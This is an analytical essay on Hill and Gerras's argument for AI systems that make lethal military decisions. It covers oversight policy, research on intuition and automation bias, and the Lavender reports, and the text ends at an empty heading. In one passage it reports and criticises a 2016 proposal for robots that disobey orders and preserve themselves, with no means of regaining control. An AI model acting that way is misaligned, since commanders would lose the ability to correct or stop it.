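# Andrew A. Hill and Stephen Gerras on AI in Military Command Decisions

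## The authors, their essays and the terms they use

Andrew A. Hill and Stephen Gerras teach at the U.S. Army War College, which educates officers for senior posts. In September 2024 they published three linked essays about artificial intelligence (AI) in war. American defense officials have long told the public that machines may advise but a person will stay in charge of the decision to kill. Hill and Gerras think this promise is based on an untested belief about human judgment and a poor understanding of what people do when they have to decide faster than they can think. They want the United States to develop AI that makes lethal decisions itself.

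Hill is a professor of strategic management who founded the college's online journal, War Room, and was its first editor. Gerras, a professor of behavioral science and retired colonel, commanded an infantry company and a transportation battalion, taught leadership at West Point and holds a doctorate in industrial and organizational psychology. They draw mostly on research on human judgment and episodes from military history, which reflects their backgrounds outside computer science.

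### The writings in order

- *Naval War College Review*, 2016. Hill and Gerras, in *Systems of Denial* (2016), warn that long success leads a military to mistake its strategic assumptions for permanent laws.
- War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, December 28, 2016. Hill and Thompson, in *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* (2016), argue that beliefs about what robots can never do are holding back weapons development. Gregg Thompson was an Army colonel teaching at the War College.
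- War Room, September 2024. In the first of the three joint essays, War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Hill and Gerras go through three things people mean by "intuition" and conclude that none guarantees humans an advantage over AI.
- War Room, September 12, 2024. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, predict that people who must approve decisions at machine speed will become bottlenecks and then take damaging shortcuts.
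- War Room, September 2024. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, conclude that the United States should lead in developing AI with lethal authority and pursue arms control alongside it.
- War Room podcast, December 2024, in two parts with the host Tom Spahr. Hill, Gerras and Spahr, in *Beyond Intuition* (2024), first discuss the claim that biology has no inherent advantage over technology. In the second part Hill, Gerras and Spahr (2024) turn to human oversight, and to the prediction that slowing AI to human speed means losing.
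- War on the Rocks, September 26, 2025. Hill and Blair, in *Alien Oracles* (2025), ask how commanders can trust advice they cannot understand, and propose "calibration gates", automatic checks that compare the outputs of several independent AI systems. Dustin Blair is an Army officer at U.S. Army Cyber Command.

Gerras had no part in the two War on the Rocks essays. *Alien Oracles* appears to be the latest piece on AI by either author.

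### Who decides, and where the person stands

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose thirty attack drones are flying toward an air base protected by a missile battery. Radar detects the objects, and software works out which are hostile, when each will arrive and which interceptor to use against it. The battery fires, and the radar scans again for any that are left.

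A human is in the loop if the battery cannot fire until an officer approves the shot, and on the loop if the battery fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. If the drones fly at 50 meters per second and the radar first detects them 15 kilometers out, they arrive in five minutes. An officer in the loop then has an average of ten seconds to approve each shot. An officer on the loop has about the same time per drone to notice that the software has wrongly identified something as a target.

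Hill and Gerras use "humans with AI" (HWAI) for the approach in which AI advises and people keep the key decisions. For example, the software ranks the drones and recommends interceptors, and the officer chooses. They take the phrase from Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who was talking about managers and workers. Their other term, "empowered military AI" (EMAI), means AI that itself makes "lethal or other high-stakes decisions amidst high uncertainty."

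Because of the last three words of that definition, the automatic defenses that navies and armies already own do not obviously count as EMAI, so their record cannot settle the argument about it. A gun that shoots at anything approaching fast applies a rule that a person chose in advance, in a situation with little to interpret. An EMAI would have to judge whether an aircraft with a dead transponder is an attacker or an airliner in trouble, or whether to let a few drones through and save interceptors for a second wave.

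The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. "In" and "on" the loop describe where the person stands, while HWAI and EMAI describe who makes the decision. Hill and Gerras leave unclear whether an EMAI could have a human supervisor. They write of systems that make lethal decisions without human intervention, but they also quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who said that people can watch over what the AI is doing but will lose if they try to intervene.

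Hill and Gerras boil the case for HWAI down to four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not replicate.
3. People and machines together have a larger set of abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

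The first 2024 essay disputes step 1. The second grants step 1 for the sake of argument and disputes the inference from step 3 to step 4. This is the more interesting target because the inference is invalid as it stands. A team can have more skills than any of its members and still do worse than one of them if handing decisions back and forth takes too much time. Whether it does depends on the task and the time available.

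### Two ideas from 2016

*Systems of Denial* is about organizations that have been winning for a long time. Hill and Gerras observe that such organizations can be persistent and even creative in denying the obvious. These organizations base their strategy on assumptions about what brings victory. While they keep winning, nobody has a pressing reason to re-examine those assumptions, and people ignore signs that they should. Eventually the organization treats the assumptions as laws rather than ideas that need checking. Hill and Gerras's example is the U.S. military, which by 2016 had gone twenty-five years without a rival. In some areas of naval operations it had faced no peer since 1943, so no defeat had shown the navy which of its assumptions no longer held.

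Hill and Thompson begin with a defeat that taught the military it had been wrong about what was possible. The printed program for the Army-Navy football game of November 29, 1941 carried a photograph of the USS Arizona above the claim that "no battleship has yet been sunk by bombs." Eight days later, aircraft destroyed several battleships at Pearl Harbor, which until then had seemed impossible. Hill and Thompson think the Pentagon was making the same mistake about robots. In their view, the line between possible and impossible weapons exists only in people's heads, and a military that draws it in the wrong place will not pay for the research that would prove it wrong, while a less inhibited rival might.

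There is a difficulty here. From the outside, an organization clinging to a false assumption looks much like one sticking to a true one, so an accusation of denial settles nothing until somebody runs a test. Hill and Thompson do propose tests, and these are the five leaps:

1. The hostage rescue test. A robot team must tell friend from foe in a confined, confusing space, and must shoot without asking permission, because there is no time to ask. It passes if it finishes faster and with fewer mistakes than the best human teams.
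2. The paratrooper test. Robots scattered without communications must find each other, form working teams and reach an objective, as American paratroopers did in Normandy.
3. The B.A. Baracus test, after the mechanic in the television series *The A-Team*. Robots must modify or build equipment from whatever is at hand to get past a problem nobody foresaw.
4. The spontaneous doctrine test. Planners deliberately give a robotic force the wrong organization or equipment for its task, and it has to discover a better way of fighting.
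5. The disciplined initiative test. Out of contact with commanders, robots receive orders that do not fit the situation, and must work out when to exceed them and when to refuse.

Only the first of these has a pass mark based on human performance. The others describe abilities, and two observers could easily disagree about whether a machine had shown them. The fifth is also a strange goal for a weapon. Hill and Thompson want machines that can justifiably disobey when they are out of contact. They add that costly robots should want to preserve themselves but must be able to overrule that desire for a higher purpose. They do not discuss how a commander would regain control of a machine that disobeyed for bad reasons.

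### "We should not" and "we cannot"

In their 2024 essays, Hill and Gerras apply this complaint about false impossibilities to AI. The first essay reuses the quotation from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould that Hill and Thompson used to make the point in 2016. The third makes the complaint more precise by distinguishing "We should not do it", a moral judgment about machines that kill, from "We cannot do it", a prediction about how well machines will perform. Hill and Gerras believe people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill so unwelcome that they convince themselves no machine could choose well. To partly explain this, they borrow a list of thirteen "fear factors" from the risk writer David Ropeik and find eight of them in advanced AI, including novelty, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe.

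Hill and Gerras are right that "should not" is no evidence for "cannot", but by the same reasoning they can't get from "can" to "should" without more premises. The premises they add are about history and politics. They say that moral objections have a dismal record of stopping terrible weapons, and that states do better at governing a weapon once both sides have it. They expect Russia and China to press ahead with AI weapons, since both have shrinking working-age populations, authoritarian rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers, and neither country will want to fall behind the United States. They also think a country without such weapons would have no influence in arms control talks about them.

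I would put less weight on the first of these than they do.

Hill and Gerras give no examples, and at least one case is awkward for their claim. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had come into general use. The premise about Russia and China is more plausible, but it is a forecast based on incentives, and the essay contains no evidence about what either country is building.

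Hill and Gerras also make a stronger claim in the third essay than in the first. At the end of the first War Room essay, they say they reject only the premise that human judgment is inevitably superior, and do not assert that it is inevitably inferior. In the third, they advise planners to assume that AI will surpass human decision-making in war, and call this "inevitable". They say they would change their minds if good-faith research failed repeatedly, probably over decades and at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Getting that result would require carrying out the program they recommend.

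### What U.S. policy requires

Hill and Gerras treat HWAI as official policy. In the second essay they write that current Department of Defense policy keeps a human in the loop for lethal decisions, and they cite Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2023 that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force." But a person can be responsible for a strike without approving it. For example, an officer who switches the battery at the air base to automatic is responsible for everything it shoots down but doesn't approve the individual shots.

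The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous weapons. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and the present one on January 25, 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

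None of this means that a person must approve every strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as any system that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The department has a review process for such weapons, which it would hardly need if it had banned them. Breaking Defense's coverage of the 2023 release quoted a statement that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

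Hill and Gerras describe the policy as stricter than it is. Their prediction about bottlenecks still applies to any unit that insists on approving each shot, whatever the directive allows. But they overstate the obstacles to EMAI. On paper, the policy does not ban it, though a developer must go through a review and meet a vague standard.

The policy may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no report of the update's release had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The memorandum uses the language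 of a human on the loop when it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action.

A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would specify that the phrase includes human supervision, a means of intervening or shutting the system down, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would ban AI entirely from one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon is also building a command for autonomous weapons. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

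It is less certain that these rules cover the kind of AI Hill and Gerras have in mind. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, even though the lethal choice increasingly lies in the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them. An EMAI in a command post would be this kind of software, and might never operate a weapon directly.

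## Whether human intuition gives commanders a lasting advantage over AI

The case for HWAI starts from the claim that people have abilities machines will never replicate. In their first War Room essay, Hill and Gerras take that ability to be intuition. They borrow a definition from Herbert Simon, a Nobel Prize-winning decision theorist and a founder of AI, who used the word for fast problem-solving that the expert cannot explain in detail. This makes the claim hard to dispute, because nobody can list what a machine would have to copy. Hill and Gerras answer that the brain is "made of meat," not magic, and that they know of no reason technology could not match it.

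They then separate three things people mean by the word: guidance from a spiritual source, instincts inherited from evolution, and skill learned from experience.

### Spiritual and inherited intuition

Hill and Gerras call spiritual intuition "metaphysical intuition." Most Americans believe in the soul, and someone who thinks God guides human conscience is unlikely to think a machine gets the same guidance. The objection is that this belief is a poor guide to research spending, because no test could settle whether it is true and no contest between officers and AI would make a believer stop thinking humans are special. That seems right, though Hill and Gerras have no evidence that religious people rate AI's abilities lower and write only that belief may have this effect. A believer might also object to machines choosing targets even while accepting that they could do it well.

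Evolutionary intuition is the set of mental shortcuts and gut feelings that helped our ancestors survive. Some of its defenders think these instincts are inherently good. Hill and Gerras reply that evolution tuned the brain to find patterns where resources were scarce, and that the shortcuts cause errors in modern settings. They worry most about leaders who rely on gut feeling when they lack facts. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says leaders report being especially likely to rely on it in those situations. Other defenders argue that AI cannot compete because it never went through human evolution. Hill and Gerras think this confuses ways with ends, since a machine that detects an ambush by a nonhuman method has still detected it.

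Hill and Gerras's reply about ends is sound, but their reply about quality is weaker than it looks. They write that history has many commanders who trusted their intuition and met disaster, but they name none, and a list of disasters would not show how often intuition saved a force. They also concede that gut feeling only has to be useful alongside AI, and an officer's unease about a quiet village could be wrong nine times in ten and still be worth a second look.

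### How experts learn to be right

Expert intuition is the most serious candidate for a lasting human advantage, but the research on it is mixed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, describes how the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. The commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognized a fire as similar to earlier ones, thought of a response that fitted, and imagined carrying it out in the building. If that revealed a problem, the commander adjusted the response, and turned to the next most plausible option only if adjusting it failed. The commanders drew on patterns they had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires.

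Researchers have since found the same process in other fields, including military command and control. Their findings are evidence of how officers decide, but not of how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by asking their peers, and the best captain in a fire department could still make worse decisions than a formula.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

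*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with human experts in predicting human health and behavior. On average the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in 63 of the studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Most of the studies come from clinical psychology and medicine, where nobody is trying to destroy the person making the prediction. The closest thing to an enemy in these studies is a patient who fakes an illness. The formulas did well there too, but an enemy army, unlike a patient, has a general staff that can work on defeating the formula.

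Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality test profiles, and built a statistical model of how each clinician judged. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model applied the same rule every time, using no information its clinician lacked, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

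Kahneman had spent much of his career studying faulty intuitions and Klein had studied good ones, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. Hill and Gerras summarize Kahneman's view as three conditions for trusting an expert: an environment regular enough to learn, repeated practice in it, and prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting meets all three. Burning buildings tend to show signs before they collapse, fires are common, and the fire commander soon sees the result. Stock trading lacks the regularity, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. Firefighters and traders may feel equally sure of themselves, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

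### Why war is a poor teacher

Hill and Gerras apply the three conditions to war in roughly these steps:

1. Experts develop reliable intuition only with a regular environment, repeated practice and prompt, clear feedback.
2. War seldom offers these. Conditions change, and the fog of war delays or hides the results of a decision.
3. Realistic training helps, but training is not war.
4. Bad decisions in war kill people, including some who would have learned from them.
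5. Officers can therefore hardly acquire true expert intuition for war outside a long conflict, and they struggle to do so even within one.

In the second step, Hill and Gerras move from "complex and uncertain" to "low-validity" as if the two were the same, but Kahneman and Klein, on whom they rely, distinguish them. In a low-validity environment, the available cues predict outcomes only weakly. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves still reliably improve the odds, so poker is both uncertain and highly valid. Kahneman and Klein's other example is warfare. They do not defend that classification at any length, and it may hold better for a firefight than for a campaign.

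Their point about the shortage of feedback is better supported. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials, 73 percent of them active-duty military, who made more than 63,000 estimates of how likely various statements were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 58 percent of the time. Every group told the researchers that this kind of feedback was new to them, but two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Part of the shortage therefore comes from institutions not tracking how accurate their officials' judgments are, which they could start doing. However, Friedman tested intuition in a survey, not decisions in command, and an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the forecasts too cautious.

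The conclusion is also too broad when applied to war as a whole. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. A battalion commander who has timed dozens of exercises may judge well how long a company needs to clear a trench, but have no idea whether shelling a city will bring its government to negotiate. Hill and Gerras's argument is much more convincing about predicting a government's response than about timing an assault.

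### Whether a machine would learn more

Even if officers learn little from war, a machine would not necessarily learn more. Kahneman and Klein list strict requirements for replacing human judgment with a formula. Its designers must know which variables matter, have a reliable measure of success and a body of similar cases, and expect conditions to stay stable enough that the formula does not go out of date. The formula must also be worth the cost, and people must keep supervising it. A bank deciding on loans can meet these requirements because it has repayment records for thousands of past borrowers. An army planning to cross a river under drone surveillance might have five recent cases, each with different terrain and a different enemy, and no agreement about why some of the crossings failed.

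One of Hill and Gerras's two answers is that AI no longer needs so much data. They point to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples, and zero-shot learning, in which it has none. Both work because the model has already trained on a huge amount of other material, so they help most when the new problem resembles something in that material.

Their other answer is that an advanced AI can survive its mistakes more easily than a person can, and is less likely to ignore the lessons. This is a real advantage where engagements are short, frequent and easy to score. If a missile battery wastes an interceptor on a decoy, every other battery could have the correction by the next day. But if an AI directing a brigade loses a battle, the cause might be bad intelligence, late fuel or bad luck. The software survives, but like a surviving colonel, it has only one ambiguous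 result to learn from.

Simulation could supply the missing cases in large numbers, but they would be useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles war. If the simulated enemy surrenders too readily, the AI learns to expect surrender. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) similarly argue in *AI Command and Staff* that machines that learn by running many simulations may learn the wrong thing if they start with bad data or none.

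The success of Meehl's formulas does not by itself show that today's AI would do as well. The formulas outperformed human judgment largely because they were consistent, whereas generative AI, which produces text and plans, can answer the same question differently on different occasions. William Barry and Blair Wilcox, both of the War College, list inconsistency among its faults in a May 2025 article for the Modern War Institute.

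### Prediction and judgment

Another objection holds even if machines come to predict better than officers. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Software might estimate that bombing a bridge has a 70 percent chance of delaying the enemy by a day and a 20 percent chance of killing refugees. Somebody still has to decide whether a day's delay is worth that risk. They argue from economics that when one good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Easier prediction would likewise give an army many more occasions for judgment, often at junior ranks.

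How much a machine can take over depends, in their view, on the data and on how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

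They add that an intelligent enemy will adapt. If an army's AI becomes very good at finding tanks, the enemy has a reason to stop relying on tanks, to corrupt the data the AI learns from, or to attack the political unity of the country using it. In *Prediction and Judgment*, a longer treatment, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) doubt that AI will have the good data and clear judgment it needs in war.

Even if Hill and Gerras are right about intuition, the point about values still holds, because people would have to choose the goals. It gives less support to requiring human approval of each strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one judgment can cover many cases when commanders can specify in advance what to do under different conditions. The dispute is then about how often commanders can do this. It is hardest under high uncertainty, and an EMAI is by definition meant for those situations.

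An enemy who changes the problem undermines human intuition as well as AI, because the patterns an experienced officer has learned become less reliable. The MIT scholar Joel Brenner (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but cannot be relied on for judgment and will not end strategic surprise, partly because data is often corrupt, secret or planted by the other side. These problems also affect human analysts, who have to work from the same data.

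### Taiwan and the unprecedented case

Some critics think the obstacle lies in how generative AI reasons. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise on July 1, 2025, in which Army strategists on their basic course used Donovan, an AI system made by Scale AI, to help them propose U.S. policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario, the students' papers, nor Donovan had mentioned Taiwan.

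Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can reason inductively, from earlier observations, but not abductively, which they describe as making inferences about problems without precedent. They think command depends on abductive reasoning. Barry and Wilcox had made the same claim in a reply to Hill and Gerras for the Modern War Institute. They accepted that human intuition may hold machines back at the operational level and below (the running of campaigns and battles), but insisted that strategy needs people. This is a large concession, because many of the lethal decisions Hill and Gerras want to hand over to machines are made at those lower levels.

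The exercise is weak evidence for the claim. Donovan left out Taiwan, which is about the most familiar subject in any discussion of war between the United States and China, and the students left it out too. The person who noticed the omission did so by induction, from a pattern seen in earlier classes. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report asking Donovan what the students had missed, and they call their evidence anecdotal. The system was also old by current standards. In another War College game 17 days later, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024.

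They also claim more generally that the algorithms behind generative AI "by design, will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances." Results in mathematics have made this very hard to defend. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician who had been working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to think language models were not particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he dropped that view because models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

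A system that solves important open problems in mathematics can contribute something new, but it might not have good new ideas about war. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a wrong one only wastes time. A commander can't check a plan for an unprecedented battle that way, and learns whether it was good by fighting. A person and a machine produced the Riemann proof together, so supporters of HWAI can also cite it for their side.

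Forecasting tournaments come closer to a commander's problem, because the questions are about politics and world events and the outcomes eventually become known. The best AI systems are probably level with superforecasters, the people with the best records in such contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. That objection doesn't apply to the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pits AI against a current team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

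Commanders mostly need conditional forecasts, such as whether a garrison will withdraw if they cut a road. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI. They are also hard to score, since nobody sees what would have happened if the road had stayed open.

### "Better than the best"

In their third essay, Hill and Gerras propose to settle the question by testing EMAI systems against human experts in simulated battles full of complexity and uncertainty. The systems would have to "be better than the best."

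The closest test of this question so far is DASH 3, one of a series of U.S. Air Force experiments in 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team tested planning software with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated conflict. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best software reached 97 percent. These results differed markedly from DASH 2, in which AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of those plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2026) also contrasted DASH 3 with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

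DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft sound plans faster than a staff can. It does not meet Hill and Gerras's standard, because it compared the best machines with typical human performance. The scores also measured whether a plan was workable, not whether it would beat an enemy trying to spoil it. The simulation could not fully handle weather, so people had to add airfield closures and delays by hand.

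Even with a better-designed test, Hill and Gerras seem to judge officers and AI inconsistently. They discount officers' realistic training because it is not war, yet they would accept an AI's victory in simulated battle as proof that it can command. If simulation is close enough to war for that, it should also give officers some of the practice and feedback they supposedly lack.

The test is also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that AI's superiority in war is inevitable. That claim would be harmless as a working assumption, like that of an engineer who assumes a design will hold, then builds a prototype and loads it until it breaks. But Hill and Gerras write, before the testing has begun, that they "feel confident" AI has no inherent performance limits. Their terms for admitting failure are also lopsided, because they allow decades of expensive research on AI before conceding failure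 but give no similar period to the belief in human superiority.

In the first essay, Hill and Gerras dismissed metaphysical intuition because no result could count against it, and they quoted the geologist Richard Fortey's complaint about theories that are adjusted to fit every new fact and never quite refuted. Their own prediction could be proved wrong, but this is unlikely to happen during the careers of the people now deciding whether to fund the AI. They could fix this by naming particular tasks in advance, such as allocating interceptors or planning a river crossing, and setting a date for each by which the AI must beat the best human staff or lose its funding.

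## Whether humans can keep approving decisions in fast combat

A team of people and machines may not outperform either alone, even if people have abilities that machines lack. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras argue that the quality of a decision depends on the conditions as well as on who makes it. For example, an officer who judges targets well when given five minutes may do it badly in ten seconds.

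The title refers to an episode of the 1950s television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap every chocolate that passes on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through, and calls for the belt to run faster. An army could make the same mistake if its commanders saw only that every recommendation had been answered on time.

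### From the conveyor belt to the kill chain

Hill and Gerras expect the problem to develop in three stages, beginning with a rising demand for decisions. More sensors, autonomous vehicles and links between them make the kill chain faster and more complicated, and people lose control of how quickly they must decide.

Some evidence of this already exists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using target-identification software called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders still made the decisions, so this also counts in favor of HWAI, though an attacker working through a list of targets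 can usually set the pace.

Human approval can become a bottleneck. Suppose software sends one officer 240 recommendations an hour, and each takes a minute to check. After an hour, 180 are still waiting. If the officer takes them in order, a recommendation that arrives at the end of that hour will wait another three, and a truck it refers to may be in a different town by then. To keep pace, the officer could spend only 15 seconds on each.

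Four officers could handle the same 240 recommendations an hour with a full minute for each, provided the recommendations arrived evenly. Hill and Gerras reply that in the worst cases everybody in the system is overloaded, so there is nobody to ask for help. That is plausible in the middle of a battle, but an army decides how many officers to assign before the battle starts. On these figures, humans can keep approving decisions if the army assigns four officers. At 24,000 recommendations an hour, it would need 400 officers, who would also have to avoid contradicting one another.

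In the third stage, the officers improvise. They know they aren't checking every recommendation as they are supposed to, and people try to get rid of the discomfort this causes, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect officers to find shortcuts, and they describe three.

An officer might approve recommendations in bundles of, say, twenty, which would turn 240 decisions into 12 and allow five minutes for each. That is still only 15 seconds per target, and the officer may never look at the nineteenth vehicle in a column, even if it is an ambulance. Hill and Gerras point out that this officer is closer to being on the loop than in it, even if the army still claims a human is in the loop.

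Excessive deference is simpler: the officer accepts whatever the software recommends. The software then makes decisions that its designers meant it only to inform.

The officer might also change the system's settings without permission. Marking alerts as less urgent would pass them down to someone more junior, and extending deadlines would make the backlog look smaller. The officer could also ask for summaries instead of full data, or let the software handle more cases by itself. Each change eases the pressure on the officer but may remove something that another part of the system needs.

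Hill and Gerras use the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to explain why this is dangerous. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that a small fault can spread before anyone stops it. For example, an officer at the air base might downgrade alerts about slow aircraft to clear the screen. If the supply software treats a lack of urgent alerts as a sign that the sky is clear, it may send fuel trucks onto the runway just as slow drones arrive. Software that learns from officers' approvals could make matters worse, because it would count 500 approvals given without thought as confirmation that it was right.

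Perrow's argument also raises a problem for EMAI. Taking out the officer removes the shortcuts, but it leaves the system tightly coupled and makes it faster. A slow human step can sometimes stop a fault from spreading. David Petraeus, who commanded U.S. forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan support autonomous weapons, but in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) they warn that if one side's systems attack at machine speed and the other's respond in kind, the two could within minutes be in an escalating exchange that no commander intended.

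### Evidence that people stop checking

Hill and Gerras's main evidence is testimony about Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, published in the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without thoroughly checking why the software chose someone. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Hill and Gerras quote another officer as saying that "the targets never end."

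The army disputes this. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In a statement quoted in GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, it called Lavender "simply a database". It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

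Even if Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is an imperfect example of what Hill and Gerras predict. By their account, the army authorized the light checks, so the officers were not departing from procedure on their own initiative. Reviewing a list of names is also less urgent than responding to thirty incoming drones. The testimony is evidence that people may stop checking when the list is long and their superiors allow it, even without pressure from the enemy.

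Missile defense is closer to the case Hill and Gerras have in mind. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the units routinely relied on its automated settings.

People can also defer to software when they have plenty of time. On July 18, 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team in a War College wargame use the AI system Donovan to help design an operation in the Pacific. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the players used it as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was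 okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in correcting the flaw.

This result comes from one team, and no comparison team began with an equally flawed plan written by a colonel. People tend to stick to the first plan they see, whoever wrote it, so the game cannot show how much of the problem came from trust in AI.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment compared how people respond to advice from AI and advice from humans. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

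By their estimate, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow it than none. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

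Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and compared their mistakes with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analyzed, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

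These results are encouraging for HWAI, and the researchers think training may explain the cadets' advantage, though they cannot prove it. But each participant judged only ten aircraft, with no backlog and no lives at stake. An officer who has spent six hours of the night reviewing 240 recommendations an hour might do much worse.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that holds in war, officers will become worse at catching the software's mistakes as the mistakes become rarer.

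### Decisions that can wait

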